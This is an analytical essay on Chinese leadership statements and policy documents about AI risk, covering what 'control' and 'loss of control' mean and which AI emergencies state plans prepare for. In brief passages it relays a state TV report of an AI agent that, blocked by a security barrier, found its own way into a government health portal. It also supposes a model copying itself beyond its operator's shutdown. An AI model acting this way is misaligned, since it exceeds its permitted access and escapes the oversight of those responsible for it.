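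Most readers of the official coverage would have missed the warning. The news report on the same page of Hubei Daily lists the remedies in the sixth point but omits his reference to the sword. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), also omits it, and covers early warning and emergency response without mentioning that Xi thought the dangers were growing. This was the second time in 2026 that a summary of his remarks left out his account of what might go wrong.

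The rest of the speech is about speeding up research and technological development. Xi makes one point to the scientists about ethics and security and five about doing more and better research. Near the beginning, he describes the rise of AI and says that the situation "urges people on, and also presses them" (形势催人，也逼人), then tells the scientists to seize a historic opportunity and speed up China's technological self-reliance. AI comes first in his list of frontier fields for major state projects.

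### The Shanghai keynote

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which also served as an international meeting on AI governance. His keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is his most detailed public statement on the dangers of AI, and the government issued it in full in Chinese and English. He began with questions he said humanity had to answer. In the Chinese text, the first is how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. The others concern ethics, the widening gap between rich and poor countries, and security when algorithms take part in decisions.

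Three later passages bear on the worst case. In the first, Xi asks governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. *Neisheng*, translated as "inherent", means growing from within. Inherent faults include inventing facts and picking up a goal in training that the developers never intended. *Yansheng* means derived, and is also the word used for financial derivatives. It would cover the effects of people using the technology, such as lost jobs or students who no longer learn to write. "Secondary" is a poor translation because it suggests that these risks matter less.

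The pair sorts risks by source rather than size, so it covers both a superintelligence that turns against its makers and a wrong answer about train times. It implies that Xi sees some of the danger as coming from the technology itself, and not only from hostile people who use it. That counts against the view that he worries about AI purely as a foreign weapon. It is less of a problem for the regime-security reading, because a chatbot that gives an unprompted account of the Tiananmen crackdown also has an inherent fault from the Party's point of view.

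In the second passage, which follows directly, Xi calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), nearly the wording of his 2023 initiative. Just before that, he uses the phrase 筑牢安全底线 (*zhulao anquan dixian*), literally "build a firm safety bottom line". The official English, "strengthen the line of security", suggests a line of defence, but a Chinese official would hear *dixian*, the same word as in bottom-line thinking.

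This is the closest Xi comes to applying his worst-case language to AI. But the phrase is common, so it is weak evidence that he meant a catastrophe. In a report on the science awards on 8 July, Xinhua used the same verb and noun to praise research on advanced materials and mineral prospecting, which it said had helped to build a firm bottom line for China's energy security. Hubei Daily printed that report on the same page as Xi's speech.

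Xi mentions loss of control in the third passage, close to the end. In the English version, he asks his listeners to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese is more urgent. In it, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more correct its direction must be, the more precise its regulation, and the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control (失控, *shikong*). The English mentions AI's "staggering speed" but omits the idea that these demands rise with it, and it changes "promptly" to "constantly". The Chinese presents loss of control as a problem that grows with the technology's progress, which fits a fear that AI will advance faster than the people in charge can control it.

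Xi doesn't say who or what would lose control, or of what, when he uses *shikong* ("loss of control"). Chinese speakers use the word for cars, crowds and tempers as well as machines. The English phrase is just as broad, and sounds like a technical term for rogue AI only to people who already know the literature on that subject. Xi also speaks of improving the measures, which suggests some already exist, but he doesn't describe any.

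Elsewhere the English makes him sound more cautious than he was. In Chinese he says that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The official translation omits the equal weight and says that China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A few words later, 安全、可靠、可控 becomes "safe, secure and controllable", which uses two English words for *anquan* and drops "reliable". The text that Xinhua released the same day, Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), has the same wording in all these places. Since some of the changes strengthen the language of danger and others weaken it, they look more like translators' habits than a plan to reassure foreigners. But an analyst working only from the English would misread both the "bottom line" and the balance with development.

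In the keynote, Xi names several dangers unrelated to machines escaping control. Immediately after the sentence on human control, he calls on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He doesn't name the United States, but its limits on chip sales are the obvious target. He warns that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the distinctiveness of national cultures, a concern that could easily extend to what foreign chatbots teach Chinese users. He also warns of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries go without the technology. The speech therefore covers both foreign pressure and ideology, in language suited to an international audience.

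Xi's concrete promises are all about spreading AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, new centres for AI applications with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He announced no comparable measures on loss of control over AI.

### Xi's talks with Trump

Xi's most specific agreement on human control of AI concerns nuclear weapons. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a state television report on whether relations over AI had reached a turning point, gives a history of the talks. Chinese and American officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a meeting in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. That statement, at least, makes clear which decision humans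 must control and the scale of the disaster if they don't.

Xi was vaguer with Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, he said the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. The Chinese for misuse is 滥用恶用, the same four characters as in the Shanghai keynote. The official English translation in July was "abuses and malicious use". In September the foreign ministry used "misuse and abuse", as quoted in *Always under human control* (Stan 2026), which omits the reference to malice.

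The opposite happened with "human control". The foreign ministry's English has AI "kept under human control", which sounds like a repetition of the keynote, so an English reader couldn't know that the Chinese word had changed from 控制 (*kongzhi*) to 管控 (*guankong*). The new word has more of a sense of administration and management. Chinese diplomats use it, for example, for managing disagreements between countries. A single substitution isn't enough to support a theory, though.

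The broadest statement about humanity in that readout is attributed to Trump, who in China's account told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity". Stan reports that the White House had not published its own version by the following morning, and that Trump had posted a few hours before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". So the statement may reflect what Beijing wanted on the record as much as what Trump wanted to convey.

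Press coverage presented Xi and Trump as opposites. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast when they met again in November. Their tone did differ, but in the Chinese readouts Xi proposes no limit on what either country may build. He asks for dialogue and coordination. In Washington he said that the two sides should draw on their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, which reads like another complaint about export controls.

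CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a practical result of the September summit, which CCTV News described as a regular channel for communicating about AI incidents. CCTV's report also described the kind of incident that Xi leaves out of his speeches. It said that an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data in June ran into a security barrier and found its own way into a government health portal, and that an American naval patrol nearly boarded a merchant ship because an AI system had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton as saying that no country wants AI to take over everything.

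State television can therefore discuss machines escaping their limits, and even an AI takeover, with a Chinese audience. That makes it harder to argue that Xi avoids such examples because the subject is taboo. But it doesn't show that he had them in mind. The accidents in the report were also all American, which made them easier to broadcast.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks, and ensure that AI is always under human control. He went back to the word *kongzhi* for "control" and repeated the exact phrase from the keynote. In the readout, the sentence follows a passage on narcotics, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

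A keyword search of the readout can also mislead. The readout quotes Trump as wanting to cooperate on farm products, energy and 超级智能, "superintelligence". In September Trump had ordered the American government to use that name for all AI, so the word no longer indicates concern about machines that surpass human intelligence. In the same text, Xi uses the ordinary term for AI.

Xi spoke more positively about AI to the other APEC leaders. In November 2025, in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, he credited AI with "opening new horizons for humanity" and named slow growth and climate change as problems. At the start of the Shenzhen summit, on 18 November 2026, he told business leaders that closer cooperation on AI would help the region grow (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The next day, a few hours before meeting Trump, he addressed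 the heads of government. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC* (2026), he called AI and the digital economy "engines of innovation-driven growth" and asked for the "broad application of AI", without attaching a warning.

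## What does "control" mean in these texts?

Xi warned of "loss of control" in Shanghai without saying who might lose control of what. The older official word 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable") is similarly unclear, because a Chinese sentence can use it without naming a controller. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum on the July 2026 keynote, says that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Official documents also use "control" to mean that machines behave reliably or that people keep authority over them.

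| Sense | Dated wording | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic technology | Xi, April 2025: 自主可控, "independent and controllable" | A foreign supplier stops selling chips |
| Political control over content and firms | Title of a Politburo session, 2025: 网络生态治理, "governing the online ecosystem" | A chatbot spreads a banned account of Tiananmen, or a platform defies its regulator |
| Cybersecurity | Arcesati, July 2026: "cybersecurity", in her list of meanings | An intruder takes over a model |
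| Reliable behaviour | Ethical Norms, September 2021: 可控性, "controllability" | A system does something its makers did not predict |
| Human authority | Ethical Norms, September 2021: 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control" | Nobody can switch a system off |

The first sense is the easiest to spot, because 自主 (*zizhu*, "independent") comes directly before *kekong*. An American chip that works perfectly fails this requirement because Washington can block the sale of the next one, while a Chinese chip meets it even when running a model that nobody can switch off. Chinese specialists treat independence and safety as separate goals. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) was published under a project on AI "safety *and* independent, controllable development". Its third author, Wen Gao, also wrote that year about catastrophe from self-improving AI.

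Political control is plainly a goal of Chinese AI policy, but officials often use other words for it. The Politburo session in the table appears in a study pack for Party members at a Beijing university, 前沿交叉科学院党委's *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025). The session's title calls for "governance" (治理, *zhili*) of the internet and a clean online space. The October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social order, also without the word *kekong*. A reader who takes every "controllable" to mean censorship will therefore misread many sentences that are about something else.

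The cybersecurity sense has the weakest support, because Arcesati gives no example of it. The closest passage in the 2021 Ethical Norms is Article 12, under which developers should improve both controllability and "resistance to interference" (抗干扰能力). The interference could come from a hacker or a faulty sensor.

Article 12 is a better example of reliable behaviour. In the full Chinese text, controllability is last in a list that also includes transparency, explainability, comprehensibility and reliability. The suffix 性, like "-ity" in English, makes each a property that engineers can improve by degrees. Human authority is different, because a system can be very predictable even if nobody has the right to stop it.

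### "Always under human control", from 2021 to 2026

The science ministry's expert committee began with a vaguer phrase, "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Its June 2019 *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* listed the phrase among eight principles, between respect for privacy and shared responsibility.

The committee explained what it meant by control in the Ethical Norms of 25 September 2021. The norms give people the right to accept or reject an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction at any time, and to terminate a system's operation at any time. The same sentence ends by requiring that AI is "always under human control" (CSET translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021).

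These read largely like customer rights. Under Article 16, suppliers should give users a simple way to leave an AI mode, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* presented the document as a matter of user rights that also suited Beijing's campaign to rein in big technology companies. Article 14 forbids firms to use data or platform monopolies to disrupt competition. But the right to terminate a system goes further than a right to close an app, and under Article 17 suppliers should be ready to help "relevant parties", which could include the state, intervene lawfully in their systems.

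The Norms also connect AI with Xi's worst-case language. Under Article 8, managers should strengthen bottom-line thinking (底线思维), assess the "potential risks" of AI development and set up early warning. So officials had applied the phrase to AI by 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. But Article 8 calls the risks managers should handle "ethical risks", and Article 3 warns against exaggerating such risks as well as underestimating them, so Article 8 is unlikely to be a warning about extinction.

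The Norms had little authority. The committee that issued them kept the power to interpret them, and other institutions "may" write more detailed versions. According to CSET's introduction, the Norms include no means of enforcement or punishments.

Xi gave the phrase much more authority on 18 October 2023. According to China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), he announced the initiative himself in his opening speech to the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme.

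The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also changed who was responsible for human control. It calls on "R&D entities" to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control. It drops the earlier rights to refuse, leave and terminate, so human control changes from something people could demand to a duty of developers. That duty is only proposed, because the initiative presents its points as suggestions to other countries.

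Xi himself used the phrase in his July 2026 keynote, among requests to "all countries" for laws and emergency systems. That placement gives governments the main responsibility.

The initiative, the Norms and the keynote all use the same sixteen Chinese characters, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下. The official English changed from "always remains under human control" in 2023 to "is always under human control" in 2026, so someone who reads only the translations could think the wording had been revised. An advisory committee used the phrase first, and the head of state was using it within five years, but none of the three texts sets a penalty for a company that builds something it cannot stop.

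### Who loses control of what?

失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") describes something going wrong, while *kekong* describes a quality that an official can demand in advance, so the two aren't exact opposites even though they share a character. A foreign chip can fail the test of independence without going out of control, and an AI system can meet a list of requirements for controllability and still go out of control later.

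Chinese grammar also makes it easy to leave out the people who lose control. The subject of *shikong* is usually the thing that goes out of control, such as a car, and the sentence doesn't have to mention a driver. Xi used the phrase 技术失控 ("technology going out of control") in his January 2026 speech.

The surrounding paragraph suggests that Xi meant the state losing control of a technology. In the full text of the speech, he first warns against government departments issuing conflicting policies and scattering their efforts, and calls for stronger "centralised, unified leadership" by the Party centre. He then asks for ways to regulate new technologies, and ends by saying that officials should manage them well (管得好), which CSIS translates as "effective oversight". The Party would give the orders, but it would be trying to control an industry and its products.

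Premier Li Qiang spoke of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses" at a business conference on 24 June 2026, three weeks before Xi's keynote (The Star's *Li*, 2026). Xi had listed loss of control over technology and ethical failures together in January, in what looks like the same pair of risks, and Qiushi had published his list at the start of June. Li was probably repeating the Party's new formula, so his speech is weak evidence of a separate worry about AI.

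Li's quoted words don't specify who would lose control, but The Star wrote in its opening sentence that "the world" risks losing control of frontier technology such as AI. *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an entry in a database at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, files the speech under "Democracy & human autonomy" and includes an AI-generated explanation. The words that The Star quoted mention neither democracy nor human autonomy, so a researcher who searched the database for Chinese concern about human autonomy would find a label that Li had not supplied.

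In the keynote, *shikong* reads more naturally as people losing control of machines. Xi gives AI's speed as the reason for improving measures against *shikong*, and earlier in the speech he calls AI a "trusted tool" that should serve humanity. Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, and describes it as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doesn't think the speech shows a concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what its makers intended. A machine can be out of control without having goals of its own, as a self-driving bus would be if it failed to brake.

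Losing control could also mean that the Party loses control of society. *Shikong* can describe a crowd, and an official might worry that AI-generated rumours could provoke one. Neither of Xi's uses directly supports that reading, because in January the subject was technology and in July the sentence was about the development of AI. He could still regard unrest as one result of losing control of the technology.

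### The essay in the Party's journal

Arcesati also draws on an essay that she says the Party's top theory journal published the day before the keynote. She doesn't name it, but her description closely matches Wen Ping (2026), *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, a Qiushi commentary dated 15 July, two days before Xi spoke. Wen Ping is a pen name. Because the essay appeared in Qiushi, it is a good guide to what the Party wanted its members to read, but it doesn't have the authority of a speech by Xi.

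The essay is about human dependence on AI. It opens with the question of whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to an algorithm's output as AI gets better at prediction. It also raises the questions of whether human work will shrink to labelling data and streamlining processes for machines, and how anyone will tell real images from fabricated ones. It does not describe a machine that deceives its makers, copies itself or resists being switched off.

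Wen Ping mainly criticizes the belief that algorithms can and should direct business, social life and the design of institutions. The essay traces this belief to the modern habit of judging everything by efficiency, and calls it another echo of "Western instrumental rationalism". Wen Ping counters it with Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not become a force that dominates people, and with Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a utensil.

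In the essay, human judgement means the ability to reach a decision without simply accepting the machine's answer. Its term for human agency is 主体性 (*zhutixing*), translated as "subjectivity". It means being the one who thinks and acts, rather than the thing that someone else measures and sorts. In Wen Ping's account, people lose it gradually as they begin to describe personal growth in "parameters", see others as user profiles, and judge relationships by what they put in and get out.

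Beyond bad habits, Wen Ping describes a "deeper danger" that AI could hold the power to decide how information, resources and opportunities are distributed, while ordinary people could neither understand nor challenge its decisions and so would no longer be the masters of technology. A small example would be a bank that let a model decide every loan, with no one able to explain a refusal. If the same thing happened across a whole society and nobody could reverse it, it would come close to a permanent loss of human control, even if no machine had escaped.

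The essay also says that correcting the myth about algorithms is necessary to guard "the bottom line of human civilization" (人类文明底线). The phrase contains *dixian*, the same term as in "bottom-line thinking", and here the Party's own journal applies it to AI and to humanity as a whole. This is better evidence for a concern about humanity than anything in the May 2023 readout. But the essay is about people losing their place as decision-makers, and its argument doesn't involve human extinction.

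The essay's remedies are mostly regulatory. Wen Ping asks for laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation, ethics reviews throughout a product's life, and ways to hold companies responsible. Wen Ping also wants the public to be more discerning about algorithmic recommendations. These proposals would give the state more power over firms, so they also involve control in the political sense, although their stated purpose is to protect people's judgement from machines. Wen Ping doesn't discuss whether the Party's own control of information might limit that judgement.

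Wen Ping writes that the more powerful the technology becomes, the more promptly institutional norms must keep up. Two days later in Shanghai, Xi used the same "the more… the more promptly" construction (越是……越要及时), but with "measures against loss of control" in place of the norms. The construction is common in Chinese, so this may be a coincidence. Both texts may also reflect the same worries, in which case Xi's "loss of control" might include gradual dependence as well as machines that misbehave.

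A week after the keynote, the Party press gave dependence more attention. On 24 July the overseas edition of People's Daily used Xi's question about technology challenging ethics as a headline. Beside it, Wang Meihua (2026) wrote a column about students handing in homework with obvious traces of AI, and compared thinking to a muscle that needs exercise. The column addressed the question about ethics but not the later passage on loss of control. Arcesati says that the Qiushi essay, taken at face value, suggests a broader idea of human control than Western debates about superintelligence do, because it includes preserving human judgement and power.

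### A test for new passages

A reader can usually identify the sense of control in a new passage with four questions, asked in this order:

1. Does *zizhu* come directly before *kekong*? If so, the passage is about domestic technology.
2. Does it say that people must be able to refuse, overrule or stop a machine, or that AI must stay under human control? Then it is about human authority.
3. Is control one of several desirable qualities of a technology, such as reliability? Then it is probably about reliable behaviour.
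4. What remedy does the passage propose? Defences against intruders point to cybersecurity, and rules on speech or platforms point to political control. The remedy can also overturn the answer to the third question.

Xi's speech to scientists on 8 July 2026 contains an ambiguous sentence, which Wen Ping quotes. Xi asks officials to promote science and technology that is good, "safe and controllable" (安全可控), and beneficial to the people. The phrase doesn't include *zizhu*, although self-reliance was a major theme of the speech, and the sentence doesn't say that anyone should have the power to stop a machine. But "safe and controllable" is listed with other good qualities of technology, which, under the third question, suggests reliable behaviour. Most of the remedies Xi went on to request also fit that reading, including risk assessment, early warning and emergency response. His request to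 protect key sites and facilities fits less well, because such protection is meant to keep people out. The best reading is reliable behaviour, with some concern about security against intruders.

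## Which AI emergencies do Party and state plans prepare for?

Official plans in China rarely describe an AI disaster. Analysts look for clues to what the leaders fear in the chapter where a plan puts AI, the other dangers it lists there, and the agency it sometimes makes responsible.

### The Third Plenum decision

The Central Committee's Third Plenum, a session held every five years to set economic and social policy, issued its decision in July 2024. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counts 300 reform measures in the decision, due by 2029, and four mentions of AI. One mention is in a list of industries to promote, another concerns international cooperation, and the other two concern oversight. Of these two, the sentence on "developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" is in the section on cyberspace and public opinion, which deals with what people read and say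 online, and the sentence on AI safety is in the chapter on national security.

In the official English text of the decision, the AI safety clause comes at the end of item 51, on "public security governance". The Chinese term for "public security", 公共安全, could equally be translated as "public safety". The item begins with emergency command and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. It ends with a promise to strengthen cybersecurity and "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

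Based on this placement, Sheehan says only that the clause appears to concern large-scale threats to the public, but he rules out chatbot content "with confidence".

The next two items in the decision strengthen his case. Item 52 covers neighbourhood-level control, public complaints and organised crime, and item 53 covers foreign sanctions and interference. If the drafters had seen AI mainly as a cause of unrest or as a weapon in foreign hands, they could have put it in one of these items, but they put it in neither.

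But the item listed closest to AI is cybersecurity, which is in the same sentence. The May 2023 security meeting had also grouped AI with networks and data, so the drafters may have kept that group together and moved it to the end of a list of disasters. The other items also vary greatly in scale, from contaminated food that might poison a few dozen people to an epidemic that can kill millions. Sheehan's argument can therefore suggest the kind of harm the leaders had in mind, but not its scale.

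China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) connects the two clauses that Sheehan separates and presents AI safety oversight as part of managing generative AI. The layout of the decision favours Sheehan, but the China Media Project has a better argument from what happened next. Seven weeks after the decision, a committee under the internet regulator published a framework of AI risks that ranged from threats to "ideological security" to an AI competing with humans for control. If that committee was carrying out the plenum's instruction, as the article suggests, AI safety again included concerns about content almost immediately.

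### What the commentaries add

The official explainer names AI risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. These are mostly slow harms, so the explainer fits poorly with Sheehan's reading. But it may have been meant as a general description of AI's risks, without regard to where the clause appeared.

Sheehan finds a different emphasis in a later opinion article in People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper. Its author called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". This is much closer to what Western safety researchers discuss, but the quoted phrases name a technology and a remedy and don't specify a harm. Since engineers can improve it through research, "controllability" most likely means reliable behaviour, which matters in a model that runs a power station as well as in one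 that might threaten humanity. The explainer probably has more authority than the article because it accompanied the decision, though an opinion article in People's Daily is unlikely to contradict the leadership.

*100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, CSIS's partial translation of a study guide from two Party publishing houses, also refers to extremes, but about trade. The guide defines secure supply chains as ones that keep working under blockade and still perform their basic functions "in extreme situations". It says the United States and other Western countries are to blame for making this urgent. It mentions AI in a question about new sources of growth, as one of the technologies driving an industrial transformation.

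The security establishment has offered a broader reading. In December 2024 an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Citing the plenum decision, the essay calls AI safety a "key area of work for the next five years". It covers dangers including deepfakes, cyberattacks, social disruption and China developing AI more slowly than other countries. It also recommends preventing the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its scenarios do not explicitly include loss of control. The official, who works at a centre devoted to Xi's security doctrine, evidently saw catastrophe, disorder at home and falling behind other countries as all within the scope of AI safety.

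### The national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Central Committee and the cabinet issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005. It covers floods, explosions, epidemics and riots. Its general requirements include both of Xi's worst-case phrases, "bottom-line thinking" and "extreme-scenario thinking" (底线思维、极限思维).

Here the leadership applies extreme-scenario thinking to disasters of every kind, which is evidence against treating it mainly as a way to outwit an opponent, as many Chinese commentators did in 2023. A later passage nearly defines an extreme event as one that is improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary (小概率、高风险、超常规). Officials should respond to such an event by promptly raising the emergency response level. The drafters give no examples, but an AI catastrophe would fit the description, as would the collapse of a large dam.

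The plan mentions AI once, in a passage on monitoring. Officials are to watch for signs of trouble in a long list of fields that starts with the weather and ends with food and drug safety, financial anomalies, network data security and AI safety (人工智能安全).

The plan's definition of an emergency does not mention AI. It covers sudden events that cause, or could cause, serious harm to society, and divides them into four classes. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical AI case to each class.

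| Class | Examples in the plan | Coordinating agency | Hypothetical AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | Floods, earthquakes, forest fires | Ministry of Emergency Management | A faulty AI forecast delays a flood warning |
| Accident | Industrial and transport accidents; cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents | Ministry of Emergency Management for workplace safety; the internet regulator for network, data and information incidents | An AI agent deletes a hospital's records |
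| Public health | Epidemics, food and drug incidents | National Health Commission | Terrorists use a model to design a pathogen |
| Social security, in the sense of public order | Crime, terrorism, mass incidents, financial emergencies | Ministry of Public Security | AI-generated rumours set off a riot |

The plan classes emergencies by the harm done, and AI could cause harm in any class, so the lack of an AI class doesn't show that the leaders dismissed the danger. But without one, it is unclear who would take charge if an AI system caused several kinds of harm at once. For especially grave emergencies, the plan allows the central leadership to set up a national command and choose who runs it.

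This plan treats AI as a matter of public safety. It doesn't mention political security or a threat to humanity, although its stated aims include national security, social stability, and protecting lives and property. It also defines emergencies as sudden, which excludes some of the harms mentioned in other official texts, such as unemployment that builds up over years or the gradual loss of human judgement that worried Wen Ping.

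### How much can a list show?

We can't infer from AI's position in the monitoring list which class of emergency the drafters had in mind, because the three items just before it all belong to different classes. Those items are food and drug safety, "financial anomalies" and network data security, in that order. The plan classifies food and drug incidents as public health emergencies and network data incidents as accidents, but it puts financial emergencies in the same class as terrorism and "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots.

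Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks. The plenum decision, the emergency plan and Xi's study session of 28 February 2025 all put AI at the end of a list, after food and drugs and then cybersecurity or data. Concordia AI reads this as the "steady integration" of the plenum's instruction into later planning. That is probably right, and if so, the later drafters were following a choice made in 2024 rather than reaching the same conclusion independently.

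An item's position in a document is stronger evidence of the drafters' intent when they passed over an obvious alternative. Items 52 and 53 of the decision therefore support Sheehan's argument more than the disasters listed before AI do, since AI may come last in that list only because it was the newest item.

### The recommendations for 2026–2030

In October 2025 the Central Committee published its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's goals for 2026 to 2030. Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* gives an unofficial translation. In the main passage on AI, which concerns the "AI+" campaign to use AI throughout the economy, the Committee tells officials to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications".

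The next sentence, on governance, calls for better "laws, regulations, policy systems, application norms, and ethical guidelines". That is almost exactly the list Xi gave the Politburo in April 2025, when he also asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The passage omits those emergency systems and turns next to the platform economy.

The 2024 decision mentioned generative AI in a section on online content, but the recommendations do not mention AI in the similar items. In the official Chinese text, item 33, on socialist values, calls for stronger management of online content, and item 34, on culture, calls for officials to manage news and online opinion together. Rules on online content would presumably cover AI-generated content anyway, so the change may mean little.

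Of the possible worst cases, falling behind comes closest to explaining the language of the AI+ passage, since a rival could take the "commanding heights" first. The passage does not present AI as a threat to political security, public safety or humanity.

### Monitoring, warning and response in practice

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* judged that few high-level documents had described AI safety measures in as much detail as Xi's April 2025 order, and contrasted the order with the vaguer plenum clause. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in DigiChina's forum, thought the order signalled "imminent regulatory action".

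The national emergency plan already imposed some general duties. An organisation where an emergency occurs must act immediately and report it truthfully to the local authorities. Officials may not delay, falsify or conceal reports, and agencies responsible for emergency plans must hold regular drills. These rules would cover an AI incident that qualified as an emergency, but the plan sets no threshold for when an AI incident qualifies.

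Rules written for AI followed on 22 September 2025, when TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that had also written the 2024 risk framework, released a practice guide to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes its contents. The guide is for companies that provide AI services, and it closely follows existing Chinese standards on cybersecurity incidents. It covers three types:

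- Harmful or illegal content
- Data leaks, tampering and poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from
- Cyberattacks, including attempts to alter a model or overwhelm a service

Companies rate incidents on four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. The highest level covers incidents such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second-highest covers incidents such as a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Companies should set up response teams, hold drills and monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time, with automatic alerts. They must also notify regulators of significant incidents.

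The example of a highest-level emergency supports the regime-security reading better than anything else in these plans. It also counts against using Sheehan's argument to predict policy. The 2024 decision separated AI safety from content, but 14 months later the guide listed harmful content as the first type of AI emergency.

Still, misinformation that threatens national security could be either a false report of a missile launch or a fake video of Xi resigning. The guide's content category also includes chatbots that teach people to hack. And the committee wrote the guide for companies that run AI services, whose most familiar problems are bad outputs, leaks and intruders.

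The guide does not address loss of control. Its containment measures include suspending the service and retraining the model, both of which require the company to still control the model. A model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere would keep running after the company shut down the service.

The committee was aware of larger dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the second version of the committee's risk framework discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, quoted by China Daily, a researcher says the framework protects the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The researcher uses Xi's phrase for all three. The emergency guide, however, contains procedures mainly for smaller and more familiar incidents.

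Legislation added little. China revised its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding an article that commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. According to Concordia AI, the article creates no new binding obligations for developers.

It is also unclear which institution would detect a dangerous model before it caused harm. Singer and Sheehan report that for months after the plenum there were no clear signs of a government-connected AI safety institution. In February 2025 a group of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible. Soon after the launch, Concordia AI noted that the association's domestic mandate and ability to test models were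 still unclear.

Some monitoring takes place outside the government. In July 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced a second version of the consultancy's platform for tracking risks from advanced models. In August, it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. As a consultancy, Concordia cannot order a company to suspend a model.

In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, the kind of emergency that the 2025 guide leaves out. Flagging these risks is an earlier step than deciding who must report a runaway model, when they must report it, and who has the authority to shut it down.

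## Which harms do China's AI rules and standards test for?

The tests that the Chinese state requires of AI companies are a useful check on what Xi says, because a leader can easily mention a danger, while testing for it costs companies money and can delay a product. The tests mostly concern the content of chatbots' answers, and much of that content isn't political.

### The 2023 measures and the register

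China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023.

The regulator's first draft, from that April, was much stricter. It required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars published proposals to soften the draft, and large technology companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The regulators accepted many of the scholars' suggestions. ChatGPT had recently shown how far ahead American companies were, and China's economy was weak. Singer and Sheehan conclude that the leadership was ready to give up some control to catch up.

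Companies that offer such services register them with the regulator and submit a safety assessment. They registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan take the faster approvals as a sign that Beijing is growing more confident it can control what chatbots say. They also report that special teams from the regulator audited companies, focusing strongly on how their models answered politically sensitive questions.

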